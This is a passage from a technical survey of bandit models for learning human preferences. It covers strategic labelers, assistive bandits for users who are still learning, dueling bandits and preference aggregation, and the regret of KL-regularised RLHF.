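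The December version of the paper reports that misleading the robot can benefit a person for 1/3 of possible preferences in this game, but for only 1/9 when the person's own pull counts as much as the robot's. The July version implied that the second share was 2/9, but calculating the areas directly confirms 1/9.

A person who makes enough pulls of her own never gains by misleading the robot. Each dishonest pull lowers her reward by at least the gap between her favourite arm and her second favourite, and she can gain at most the full value of her favourite from each pull the robot makes later. For the person above, the gap is 0.2 and the favourite is worth 0.6, so she is sure to be honest if she makes more than three pulls for each one the robot makes, whatever the others do.

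This guarantee is much less useful when the robot takes most of the actions. If it acted for 1,000 steps after learning, the same argument would require more than 3,000 pulls from her. Each pull would also add to regret if her favourite was not the best compromise. In a small grid world, Fickinger and colleagues found that a strategic person became honest only once she cared roughly 100 times as much about her own demonstration as about what the robot did afterwards.

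Even people who are completely honest reveal only their favourite arms. To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen that arm before. People who prefer to get rewards sooner then choose the arms in order from best to worst, revealing their full rankings. An arm scores 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. Half the time, the robot picks an arm with probability proportional to its score, and otherwise it picks one at random. With $M$ arms, the best possible average reward is at most on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ times what this method achieves.

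The method still doesn't show how strongly people prefer one arm to another. In the example with the compromise in the middle, the middle arm is the best but scores 1 point, while the other two score 1.33 each. The robot would pick the middle arm about 30% of the time, less often than either of the others.

### Feedback that costs nothing to falsify

A labeler who compares two chatbot responses usually doesn't have to use the one she picks, so lying about her preference doesn't leave her with a worse response. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for both contextual bandits and problems with several steps. Each labeler compares a fixed set of options according to the Bradley-Terry model but may answer as if she had different preferences. The learner then chooses a policy to maximise the labelers' average reward.

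One strategic labeler can provably cause an existing method to learn an almost arbitrarily bad policy. In one example, the labeler disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody, which gives her much more influence over the result.

Removing every incentive to lie can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ labelers, any method that removes all such incentives achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof uses the voting result again: such a method has to follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options, and either can be very bad for the group. More data doesn't help, because the limit holds even if the learner knows exactly what preferences each labeler has reported.

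Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves labelers little to gain by lying. It estimates separately how much each labeler cares about each feature, then takes the median across labelers. The median limits exaggeration because a labeler who already cares more than the median about a feature can't raise the median by claiming to care more. To allow for estimation error, the method picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

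Labelers can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, the possible gain shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$ if the comparisons cover the options well. The guarantee also requires that the learner can adjust the policy's average value on each feature independently. This is a strong assumption for a chatbot, where making answers more detailed usually makes them longer.

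If labelers are honest, the policy approaches the best one for the group as the number of labelers grows and each provides enough comparisons. But this depends on the median being close to the average. If two labelers don't care about a feature and a third gives it a weight of 9, the average is 3 but the median is 0. Using the median protects the group from someone who exaggerates, but it would also ignore a minority's strong, honest preference.

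## What if the person is still learning what they want?

The teachers in the models so far know what they want, even if they make mistakes or lie about it. But someone setting up a desk may need to try several arrangements before she learns which one suits her. A robot that treats her early attempts as settled choices will misjudge what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation as a bandit problem.

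In each round, the person suggests an arm, based on the pulls and rewards she has seen so far. The robot then pulls that arm or a different one. She sees which arm the robot pulled and the resulting reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions and its own pulls. Suggestions carry no penalty, so regret is calculated as in an ordinary bandit. Each arm's mean reward stays constant, so she is discovering fixed preferences, not forming new ones in response to the robot.

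Chan and colleagues contrast the assistive bandit with the inverse bandit, in which the person pulls the arms herself and the robot watches and tries to infer the arms' rewards from her choices. In the assistive bandit, the robot doesn't need to know every reward, but it decides which rewards she sees and therefore what she can learn.

### Helping someone who knows, and someone who doesn't

A person who already knows the arms' means is easy to help, even if she often makes mistakes. Suppose her suggestions are independent from round to round and she suggests the best arm more often than any other. The robot can then pull whichever arm she has suggested most often so far. The chance that her mistakes outnumber her correct suggestions falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the robot's total expected regret stays finite however long the horizon. If $f_i$ is the probability that she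 suggests arm $i$ and $i^*$ is the best arm, the regret is at most

$$\sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu(i)}{\left(\sqrt{f_{i^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

If two arms have means that differ by 0.2 and the person suggests the better one 80% of the time, this bound is 1. A robot that always followed the suggestions would lose 0.04 per round on average, forever.

A person who is still learning is harder to help. The robot learns about the arms only through her, so it can't know more about them than she has observed. The problem is therefore at least as hard as an ordinary bandit, where regret must grow with the logarithm of the horizon.

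A robot can still make the average loss per round shrink to zero if the person suggests the arm with the best average reward to date more often than any other arm. The robot has to pull every arm from time to time, whatever she suggests, and otherwise pull the arm she has suggested most often. These exploratory pulls must become rarer but never stop. For example, the robot could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the arms in turn. Over a million rounds it would explore 1,000 times, or 0.1% of the time. The person would see enough of each arm for her averages to approach the true means, and she would eventually have suggested the best arm most often.

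### How the pair gets stuck

A robot that assumes the person already knows what she likes has no reason to explore for her. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then keep losing reward at a constant rate. In their example, the person knows the value of one arm but not the other. She greedily suggests the arm she currently thinks is better, and the robot pulls the arm she has suggested most often.

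Suppose the familiar arm is worth 0.4 and the new one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) The person starts from a uniform prior, so she expects 0.5 from the new arm and suggests it in round 1. The robot pulls it and gets 0, which happens 30% of the time. Her estimate falls to 1/3, so she suggests the familiar arm in round 2. Each arm now has one suggestion, and the robot breaks the tie by pulling the familiar arm, the latest one suggested. She has learned nothing more about the new arm, so she suggests the familiar one again in round 3, and it leads by two suggestions to one. The same thing happens every round after that, so the lead keeps growing and the pair loses an average of 0.3 per round compared with pulling the new arm.

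A greedy person would get stuck in the same way without a robot, so in that case the robot only fails to help. But it can also trap someone who would have recovered alone. Suppose the person suggests a random arm 10% of the time and is otherwise greedy. After the same bad start, she still suggests the new arm in about 5% of rounds. If she were pulling the arms herself, she would eventually discover that it is better. But the robot treats these suggestions as mistakes and overrules them, and there is about a 90% chance that it never pulls the new arm again.

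When the person knows her preferences, her random mistakes cancel out over many rounds, so a robot can safely ignore them. But if she is still learning, a mistake about an arm lasts until she sees more results from that arm.

### A poor strategy that is easy to help

The people who are easiest to help aren't always the best learners. In win-stay-lose-shift, a simple strategy for arms that pay either 1 or 0, the person repeats the last arm if it paid 1 and otherwise switches to another at random. Because she remembers only the last arm and its reward, she never settles on the best arm. With two arms that pay off 80% and 40% of the time, in the long run she spends a quarter of her rounds on the worse arm and loses an average of 0.1 per round compared with always choosing the better one.

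With the right robot, however, she can do as well as the best possible bandit strategy. Suppose there are three arms, A, B and C:

- In round 1, the robot pulls A, which pays 1. She suggests A again in round 2, so the robot knows that A paid.
- In round 2, the robot tries B instead, which pays 0. She suggests C in round 3, so the robot knows that B failed. It ignores the suggestion of C, which she picked at random.
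- In round 3, the robot goes back to A.

Her suggestion matches the last arm pulled if and only if that arm gave a reward of 1, so it always reveals the last reward. The robot therefore has the same information as an agent that sees the rewards directly, and it can follow any bandit strategy.

A person who learns more carefully may reveal less to the robot. If one arm has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 pulls and no other arm has a similar success rate, one more success or failure won't change which arm she suggests, so the robot can't tell from her suggestion whether the latest pull succeeded.

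The result depends on the robot knowing that she plays win-stay-lose-shift and on rewards having only two values. She also has to respond to the arm the robot pulled, not the one she suggested. Her strategy doesn't have to be sensible, though. Chan and colleagues point out that she could suggest one arm after every success and another after every failure, using her suggestions only as a code.

### How much the suggestions have to reveal

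Chan and colleagues generalise this with a lower bound on how much the robot must learn from the person. If the robot pulls a wrong arm in round $t$ with probability at most $f(t)$, and each of the $N$ arms is equally likely to be the best, then her suggestions up to that round must carry at least

$$(1 - f(t))\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how often anyone can guess an unknown correctly from limited information.

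Identifying the best of four arms takes 2 bits. The bound requires 0.8 bits for a robot that is wrong at most 10% of the time. The proof rounds one term up to a whole bit, and using the exact value raises the requirement to about 1.37 bits. With two arms, the published bound is never above zero, so it imposes no constraint.

The person can reveal only what she has seen, so the robot can learn no more about what she wants than her suggestions convey about her past rewards. If the robot always pulls the arm that currently looks best, she may never see enough to pass on. Even if she sees every arm often, her suggestions may not show what she has learned.

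### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these results on four arms over 50 rounds, with each arm's success rate drawn from a uniform prior. They simulated people with five learning strategies:

- an epsilon-greedy learner, who suggests a random arm 10% of the time and otherwise the one with the best average so far
- win-stay-lose-shift
- Thompson sampling
- upper-credible limit, a noisy relative of upper confidence bound algorithms that serves as a model of human choices
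- Gittins indices, the best of the five when playing alone

A sixth simulated person knew the success rates but suggested a random arm 10% of the time.

The robot was a recurrent neural network whose only inputs in each round were the last arm pulled and the person's new suggestion. Chan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate network for each type of person, on about 500,000 simulated games. Training used the hidden rewards, which are available in a simulator but not from a real user.

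When the robot assumed the correct strategy for the learner, it reduced the regret of every learner except the one using Gittins indices. Win-stay-lose-shift improved most, from a regret of about 7.3 alone to 3.5 with help. This was still higher than the best unaided learner's regret of 3.2, a difference Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. Imperfect training also explains why the robot made the Gittins learner slightly worse, since a perfect robot could always have copied her suggestions.

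They then paired each robot with people it had not trained on. The table shows how much reward each robot added over 50 rounds, compared with the person playing alone. Always pulling the best arm would earn 40 on average.

| Person's actual strategy | Robot assumes the correct strategy | Robot assumes epsilon-greedy | Robot assumes she knows the success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
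| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper-credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins indices | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that assumed they already knew the success rates than with no robot. The epsilon-greedy learner lost the most, which is consistent with the lock-in argument, because the robot can mistake her exploration for error.

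A robot can also do harm if it assumes the wrong kind of learner. A robot trained to help a Thompson sampler left the epsilon-greedy learner 2.18 worse off, and one trained on Gittins indices left win-stay-lose-shift 2.21 worse off. The robot trained on the epsilon-greedy learner was the safest, since it helped every learner except the Gittins learner. But this pattern comes from five strategies in one small game, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it would hold for others.

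In the simulations, the pair's regret also tended to be lower when the person's first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm, with a correlation of −0.82 between information and regret across these strategies and several variants. People who chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

In another version, the robot could pull an arm itself or let the person pull one, so it had to give up control to learn from her. The trained robots first pulled arms evenly to show her what each was like, then watched her choose, and finally pulled the arm they judged best. Robots that assumed she already knew the success rates skipped the first stage.

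The simulated games also didn't test whether a robot could correct wrong beliefs about the person as it went along. Each robot had learned to expect a single strategy from the person, but a more flexible robot could train on a mixture of strategies and work out which kind of learner it was helping.

### Is the model too simple?

Chan was critical of the paper when he reviewed it in 2026, seven years after it appeared. He still thought the core idea was right, because people often find out what they like only by experiencing it, and an assistant that ignores this can draw the wrong conclusions. He considered the lock-in result the main contribution. The paper calls it surprising that an informative person can be easier to help than a skilled one, but this now seemed fairly obvious to him.

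Chan's main worry was that the setting might be too simple to be interesting. He also noted that the paper gives no usable method for taking a person's learning into account, since it leaves the problem to a neural network trained in simulation. The table supports this criticism. A designer would have to know how a real user learns before training a robot to help her, and a wrong guess can be worse than offering no help. Chan thought even a simple application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

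Some human data existed at the time. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six-armed slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. The algorithm made suggestions and the person decided, which reversed the roles in the assistive bandit.

An algorithm's performance alone did not always predict how well it did with a person. Plain UCB had a regret of 23 alone, and a version that explored less as the game went on had a regret of 22. But people paired with that version had about 6 points less regret than people paired with plain UCB. A mostly greedy algorithm did much worse alone, with a regret of 36, but people paired with it did about as well as those paired with plain UCB.

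Pandya and colleagues found that people switched to the algorithm's suggestion only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but that the suggestions influenced which arms they chose in later rounds. One group of players explored widely and then became greedy, while the other explored at a steady rate throughout. In the assistive bandit, a robot trained on one fixed strategy would therefore be wrong about many users, and about others once they had adapted to the robot.

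### Inferring rewards from a learner's choices

Later work has mostly returned to the inverse bandit, where the observer cannot influence the learner. An expert's choices reveal only her favourite arm, but a learner gives up on a very bad arm sooner than on a slightly bad one. The time she spends on each arm therefore helps reveal its value. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) uses this to estimate the arms' rewards from a single learner's choices.

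One of their learners pulls all the arms in turn and drops an arm once its average falls clearly below the best. The rule for dropping an arm depends on the horizon and the number of pulls so far, so an observer who knows the rule can use the time of an arm's last pull to estimate how much worse it is than the best. With a horizon of 10,000 and the least exploratory version of the rule, an arm dropped after 460 pulls is about 0.40 worse than the best, and one dropped after 1,840 pulls is about 0.20 worse.

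Efficient learners are harder for an observer to learn from. Guo and colleagues prove that the error in an arm's estimated reward can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the expected number of times the learner pulls it. An efficient learner pulls a bad arm only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces the lower bound on the error by only about 30%. A learner who explores more loses more reward but lets the observer estimate the arms more accurately.

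The observer also has to know a lot about how the learner chooses. An explore-then-exploit learner with a fixed schedule explores in the same way whatever the rewards are, so her choices reveal which arm she preferred but not by how much. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove more generally that if the observer knows only that the learner's regret is sublinear, no method can recover the full set of rewards from every such learner. The observer can still do almost as well as the learner by copying her previous choice.

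An observer can learn more if the learner eventually picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, as in the noisy version of the multi-principal bandit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer who knows $\beta$ can then recover the rewards from how often she picks each option, up to a constant added to all of them. The same mistakes that reveal her preferences also keep her regret growing linearly.

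A person's current beliefs about the rewards may matter more to an assistant than the true rewards. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) tries to recover these beliefs from the choices of a learner who picks each arm with probability proportional to how promising it looks, as in Thompson sampling. The observer has to estimate these probabilities, which is easiest if the learner updates her beliefs only after a batch of pulls. It must also know her initial uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are to calculate how uncertain she still is about each arm.

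The method works in simulations while the learner is exploring, but it becomes unreliable once she has nearly settled on one arm. In one version, mistaking a choice probability of 0.1% for 1% changes the estimated gap by about 0.76 times her remaining uncertainty about that arm, while the same 0.9-point error near 40% changes it by only about 0.02 times.

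## What can be learned when people only compare options?

The models described so far treat people's comparisons as evidence about numerical rewards. A dueling bandit, in which the agent shows two options and learns only which one the person preferred, does not have to assume that such rewards exist.

Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced this problem in 2009, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. Their main example is an organisation's internal search engine, which has to choose among several built-in ranking methods. It mixes the results of two methods into one list, and users' clicks show which method they prefer. In a companion paper, Yue and Joachims let the options vary continuously. Their agent tries a small random change to its current settings and moves in that direction if the change wins the comparison.

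A preference matrix lists the probability $p_{ij}$ that arm $i$ beats arm $j$, for every pair of arms. Suppose one arm, labelled $*$, beats every other arm more than half the time. If the agent shows arms $i_t$ and $j_t$ in round $t$, its regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\left(p_{*i_t} - \tfrac12\right) + \left(p_{*j_t} - \tfrac12\right)}{2}$$

A comparison adds to regret only when it includes an inferior arm. If people prefer the best arm to arm B 60% of the time, comparing the two adds 0.05. The agent can avoid regret only by comparing the best arm with itself, which teaches it nothing. This regret measures how often people would have preferred the best arm, not how much better off they would have been with it.

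A variant called weak regret counts only the better of the two arms shown, which suits a user who takes whichever of the two she prefers. Exploration then adds much less regret, because the agent can keep showing the best arm while it tests others. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes an algorithm, Winner Stays, that keeps the winner of each contest and matches it against new challengers. Its expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the horizon is.

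### Choosing which arms to compare

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, adapted the upper confidence bound idea to comparisons. In each round $t$, their agent takes four steps:

1. For each pair of arms, it computes an optimistic estimate of the chance that $i$ beats $j$. This is $i$'s share of wins so far plus $\sqrt{\alpha \ln t / n_{ij}}$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times it has compared them and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores.
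2. It finds the arms whose optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against every other arm, and picks one of them at random as the champion.
3. It picks as the opponent the arm with the highest optimistic chance of beating the champion. The champion's chance against itself is always 1/2.
4. It compares the two arms and records the result.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds, with $\alpha = 0.51$, arm A has won 240 of 400 comparisons with B and 195 of 300 with C. The optimistic estimates of B's and C's chances of beating A are 0.494 and 0.458. Both are below 1/2, so neither arm can be the champion or is as strong an opponent for A as A itself, and the agent shows A twice. But the bonus grows slowly with $t$, and at about round 2,550 B's estimate rises above 1/2 and the agent tests B again.

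In the 2014 version of the paper, Zoghi and colleagues prove that regret grows at most on the order of $K \ln T$ for a fixed preference matrix, which matches a lower bound from Yue and colleagues. The bound is linear in $K$, even though there are about $K^2/2$ probabilities to learn, because the agent only has to establish that every other arm loses to the best one.

### What does "best" mean without rewards?

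A Condorcet winner is an arm that beats every other arm head to head. The Borda winner is the arm with the highest average win rate against the others. Zoghi and colleagues aim for the Condorcet winner because users would choose it over the Borda winner in a direct comparison. They add that an ordinary bandit algorithm can find the Borda winner by treating each comparison between an arm and a random opponent as a pull of that arm.

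There may be no Condorcet winner. Stanford's course slides give an example with three groups of voters, here taken to be equally large:

- Group 1 prefers pepperoni to mushroom to Hawaiian.
- Group 2 prefers mushroom to Hawaiian to pepperoni.
- Group 3 prefers Hawaiian to pepperoni to mushroom.

Two-thirds of voters prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two-thirds prefer mushroom to Hawaiian, and two-thirds prefer Hawaiian to pepperoni. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. All three pizzas have an average win rate of 1/2, so the Borda rule can't separate them either.

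The Copeland winner, the arm that beats the most others, always exists, although several arms may tie. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) proves that an agent can have regret of order $K \ln T$ against it. Another solution is to choose at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the options such that no option beats a random draw from it more than half the time. For the pizzas, the lottery gives each a probability of 1/3. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

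Preferences can contain cycles and still have a clear top choice. Zoghi and colleagues estimated the preferences among 64 search rankers from simulated clicks, then looked at subsets of every size. At each size, more than 97% of subsets had a Condorcet winner, a ranker preferred to each of the others. The share of subsets whose members could all be ranked consistently fell quickly as the subsets grew.

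### Pooling raters who disagree

The Condorcet and Borda winners can differ even when both exist. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response beats the others. It also shows the rewards from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, with C's reward set to 0.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
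|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 1.52 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner and gets the highest fitted reward. The model predicts that raters prefer B to A 63% of the time, but they do so only 45% of the time.

This happens because the model has just one number per response and can't match all three percentages. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that, for every response $i$, the best fit satisfies

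$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

The left side is the response's predicted total wins, and the right side is its actual total. A response with a higher fitted reward has a higher predicted total, so the fitted rewards rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates.

The result depends on which pairs the raters compare. If they never compared B with C, the fit would put A first. C affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. Both groups rank it directly below B, so B's wins over it raise B's reward. Without C, A would beat B 55% to 45%.

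### What comparisons can't reveal

Whether B is a bad choice depends on how strongly the raters feel. Suppose each rater values her first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. Then B is worth 0.725 on average and A is worth 0.55. If instead the majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.9, A is still worth 0.55 but B is worth 0.505.

Raters who always pick the response they prefer give the same answers in both cases, so an agent can't tell from them which case it is in. As in the multi-principal bandit, any agent must therefore lose reward in one of the cases, here an average of at least about 0.036 per round.

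In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove general versions of these results. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what criterion she applied or random error. With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by average win rate, whatever the hidden context. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

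The fit does recover that ranking under some conditions, mainly when the hidden context shifts each option's utility independently and with the same distribution, as random errors of judgement might. Differences in values often violate this condition. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants learns to say less about a grant for low-income students because most of its users have high incomes. The majority gains slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a lot.

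Ranking by average win rate also rewards dishonesty. In the example with A, B and C, the majority could make A win by claiming to prefer C to B. This works once more than 35% of all raters do it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effects of hidden context in a public dataset where raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of prompts, the one trained on harmlessness alone for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. They then trained models to predict a range of utilities for each response, and judged responses by the low end. In one version, using the low end reduced the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. They did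 not test chatbots trained with these reward models.

### Newer results on aggregation

A reward model can contradict even a unanimous preference if its form is too restricted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that when rewards are linear in an option's features, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank option B above option A even if every voter prefers A. An unrestricted fit can't do this, because the option everyone prefers always has the higher average win rate.

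According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy show that changing how much each comparison counts in a Bradley-Terry loss can make it respect both unanimous and majority preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a similar reweighting that limits the influence of near-copies such as C.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* also cites a proof that RLHF picks the Condorcet winner if a single person labels each pair. This follows from the Borda rule, because with one label per pair every win counts as 100%. But the option it picks is the Condorcet winner only among those labels. In the example, the single label comparing A with B would favour B 45% of the time.

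The same paper reports that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This can't be true for every fixed set of options. If each annotator is equally likely to have any ranking of three options, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%.

Some methods, such as Nash learning, do not fit a reward. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that it produces a maximal lottery, whereas RLHF without KL regularisation picks the Borda winner. In the example, Nash learning would always choose A, which 45% of raters rank last.

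### What the Bradley-Terry assumption adds

The Bradley-Terry model puts all options on a single scale. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C 78% of the time. An agent can therefore learn about a pair it has never compared, and describing 64 rankers takes 63 reward differences instead of 2,016 separate probabilities. The single scale also rules out cycles and ensures that the Condorcet and Borda winners are the same.

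Even when the arms have a consistent ranking, the best arm may not have the highest average win rate. In an example from *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026), arm 1 beats arm 2 55% of the time and arm 3 80% of the time, while arm 2 beats arm 3 95% of the time. Arm 1 is the best because it beats both others, but arm 2 has a higher average win rate, 0.70 against 0.675. An algorithm that keeps only the arm with the highest average would therefore discard arm 1.

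*Beat the Mean Bandit*, by Yue and Joachims, allows preferences to violate a strong form of transitivity. Its parameter $\gamma$ is 1 if the preferences satisfy this condition and larger the more they violate it. The paper's regret bound grows with $\gamma^7$. Zoghi and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was 47.3 for the 64 search rankers, which makes the bound about 500 billion times larger than if $\gamma$ were 1. Zoghi and colleagues' own algorithm avoids this factor because it only requires that a Condorcet winner exist.

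Aiming for the Borda winner is harder when preferences don't fit on a single scale. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) shows that if preferences can change arbitrarily over time, the best achievable regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for ordinary bandits. To learn which of two strong arms has the higher average win rate, the agent may have to compare them with weak arms. Each such comparison adds regret no matter how close the strong arms are, much like the fee in an active bandit.

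If the Bradley-Terry model holds, comparisons can be almost as useful as seeing rewards. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) prove that under this model, when rewards are linear in $d$ features, regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ plus a term that depends on $T$ only through logarithms. The $d\sqrt{T}$ term matches the known lower bound.

Earlier bounds multiplied the main term by a factor $\kappa$ to account for comparisons so lopsided that their outcomes provide little information. This factor exceeds 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5. Ben Yahmed and colleagues can leave $\kappa$ out of the main term because a good learner soon compares mostly near-best options, and close comparisons provide the most information about small differences in reward.

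But $\kappa$ remains in the other term, which is of order $\kappa d^3$. With ten features and the same range of rewards, that term stays larger than the main one for more than a trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with 30 options, the algorithm did better than this suggests. It beat most earlier methods and roughly matched one that also avoids $\kappa$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave models other than Bradley-Terry to future work.

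Close contests also make an agent's behaviour hard to reproduce. Deb and colleagues point out that the outcomes of these contests are nearly coin flips, so two runs with the same raters can soon compare different pairs and produce different training data for a reward model. Their algorithms round estimates so that both runs choose the same pairs throughout, except with probability $\rho$. Under strong transitivity, this multiplies the regret bound for $K$ arms by about $K^2/\rho^2$, or 40,000 for ten arms and a $\rho$ of 5%. Under weaker transitivity, their bound grows with $K^4$ instead of $K^2$, and they don't know whether this faster growth is necessary.

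## What have bandit models shown about training language models on preferences?

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually penalise it for moving away from a reference policy. This penalty, which dueling bandits leave out, changes which behaviour counts as best and makes learning much easier.

### A bandit with a penalty

Theorists usually start from the same contextual bandit as the Stanford slides, in which a rater compares whole responses to a prompt. For each prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ (the language model) should choose responses $a$ to maximise

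$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(x,a)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, and the KL term is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses from $\pi$. A larger $\eta$ weakens the penalty.

To find the best policy, multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(a|x) = \frac{\pi_0(a|x)\,e^{\eta r(x,a)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{a}\pi_0(a|x)\,e^{\eta r(x,a)}$$

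Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln Z(x) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)/\eta$.

The table works this out for three responses.

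| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at η = 2 | Best policy at η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 17.9% | 0.01% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 29.2% | 1.0% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 52.9% | 99.0% |

At $\eta = 2$, the best policy still gives the worst response almost a fifth of the time. Its average reward is 0.675 and its penalty is 0.161, leaving a total of 0.514. A policy that always gave C would have a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.805, leaving a total of 0.195, which is lower than the reference policy's 0.35.

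### From square-root to logarithmic regret

KL-regularised regret is the sum of $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)$ over all rounds, where $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$. Xiong and colleagues published the first provably efficient algorithm for this problem in 2023. Their analysis required on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, which corresponds to regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, as in an ordinary bandit. Zhao, Ye and colleagues reduced the regret to order $\ln T$ in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

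The improvement is possible because the penalty makes small errors much less harmful. In an ordinary bandit, an agent that misjudges two arms by 0.1 may pick one that is 0.1 worse. With the penalty, the same error shifts the probabilities only a little, and a small shift near the best policy barely changes the total. In the example with $\eta = 2$, an agent that underestimates C's reward by 0.2 loses 0.0099 per round, by the formula above. If it underestimates C by 0.1, it loses 0.0025, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

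Estimation errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$. After a million rounds, the total loss is therefore on the order of $\sum 1/\sqrt{t}$, or about 2,000, if each round's loss is proportional to the error, but only $\sum 1/t$, or about 14, if it is proportional to the squared error. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier researchers missed this slower growth because they discarded the terms containing the penalty and then reasoned as if the problem were an ordinary bandit.

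Zhao and colleagues' algorithm is a version of UCB. In each round, the agent samples from the reference policy reweighted by its reward estimates plus the usual bonus for uncertainty. The regret is at most of order

$$\eta\, d\, \ln(NT)$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions that the agent considers possible. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how much new prompts and responses can still surprise the agent after it has seen others. The true reward function has to be one of the $N$ candidates.

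In this version, the agent receives a noisy reward after each response instead of a comparison. Zhao and colleagues point to tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. They say that known techniques from dueling bandits would extend the result to comparisons.

The logarithmic bound doesn't contradict the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound for ordinary bandits, because it grows with $\eta$, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. With $\eta = 1{,}000$ and a million rounds, $\eta\ln T$ is about 13,800, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. Ignoring the other factors, the logarithmic bound is therefore an improvement only if the penalty is strong enough for the number of rounds.

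### Greedy sampling

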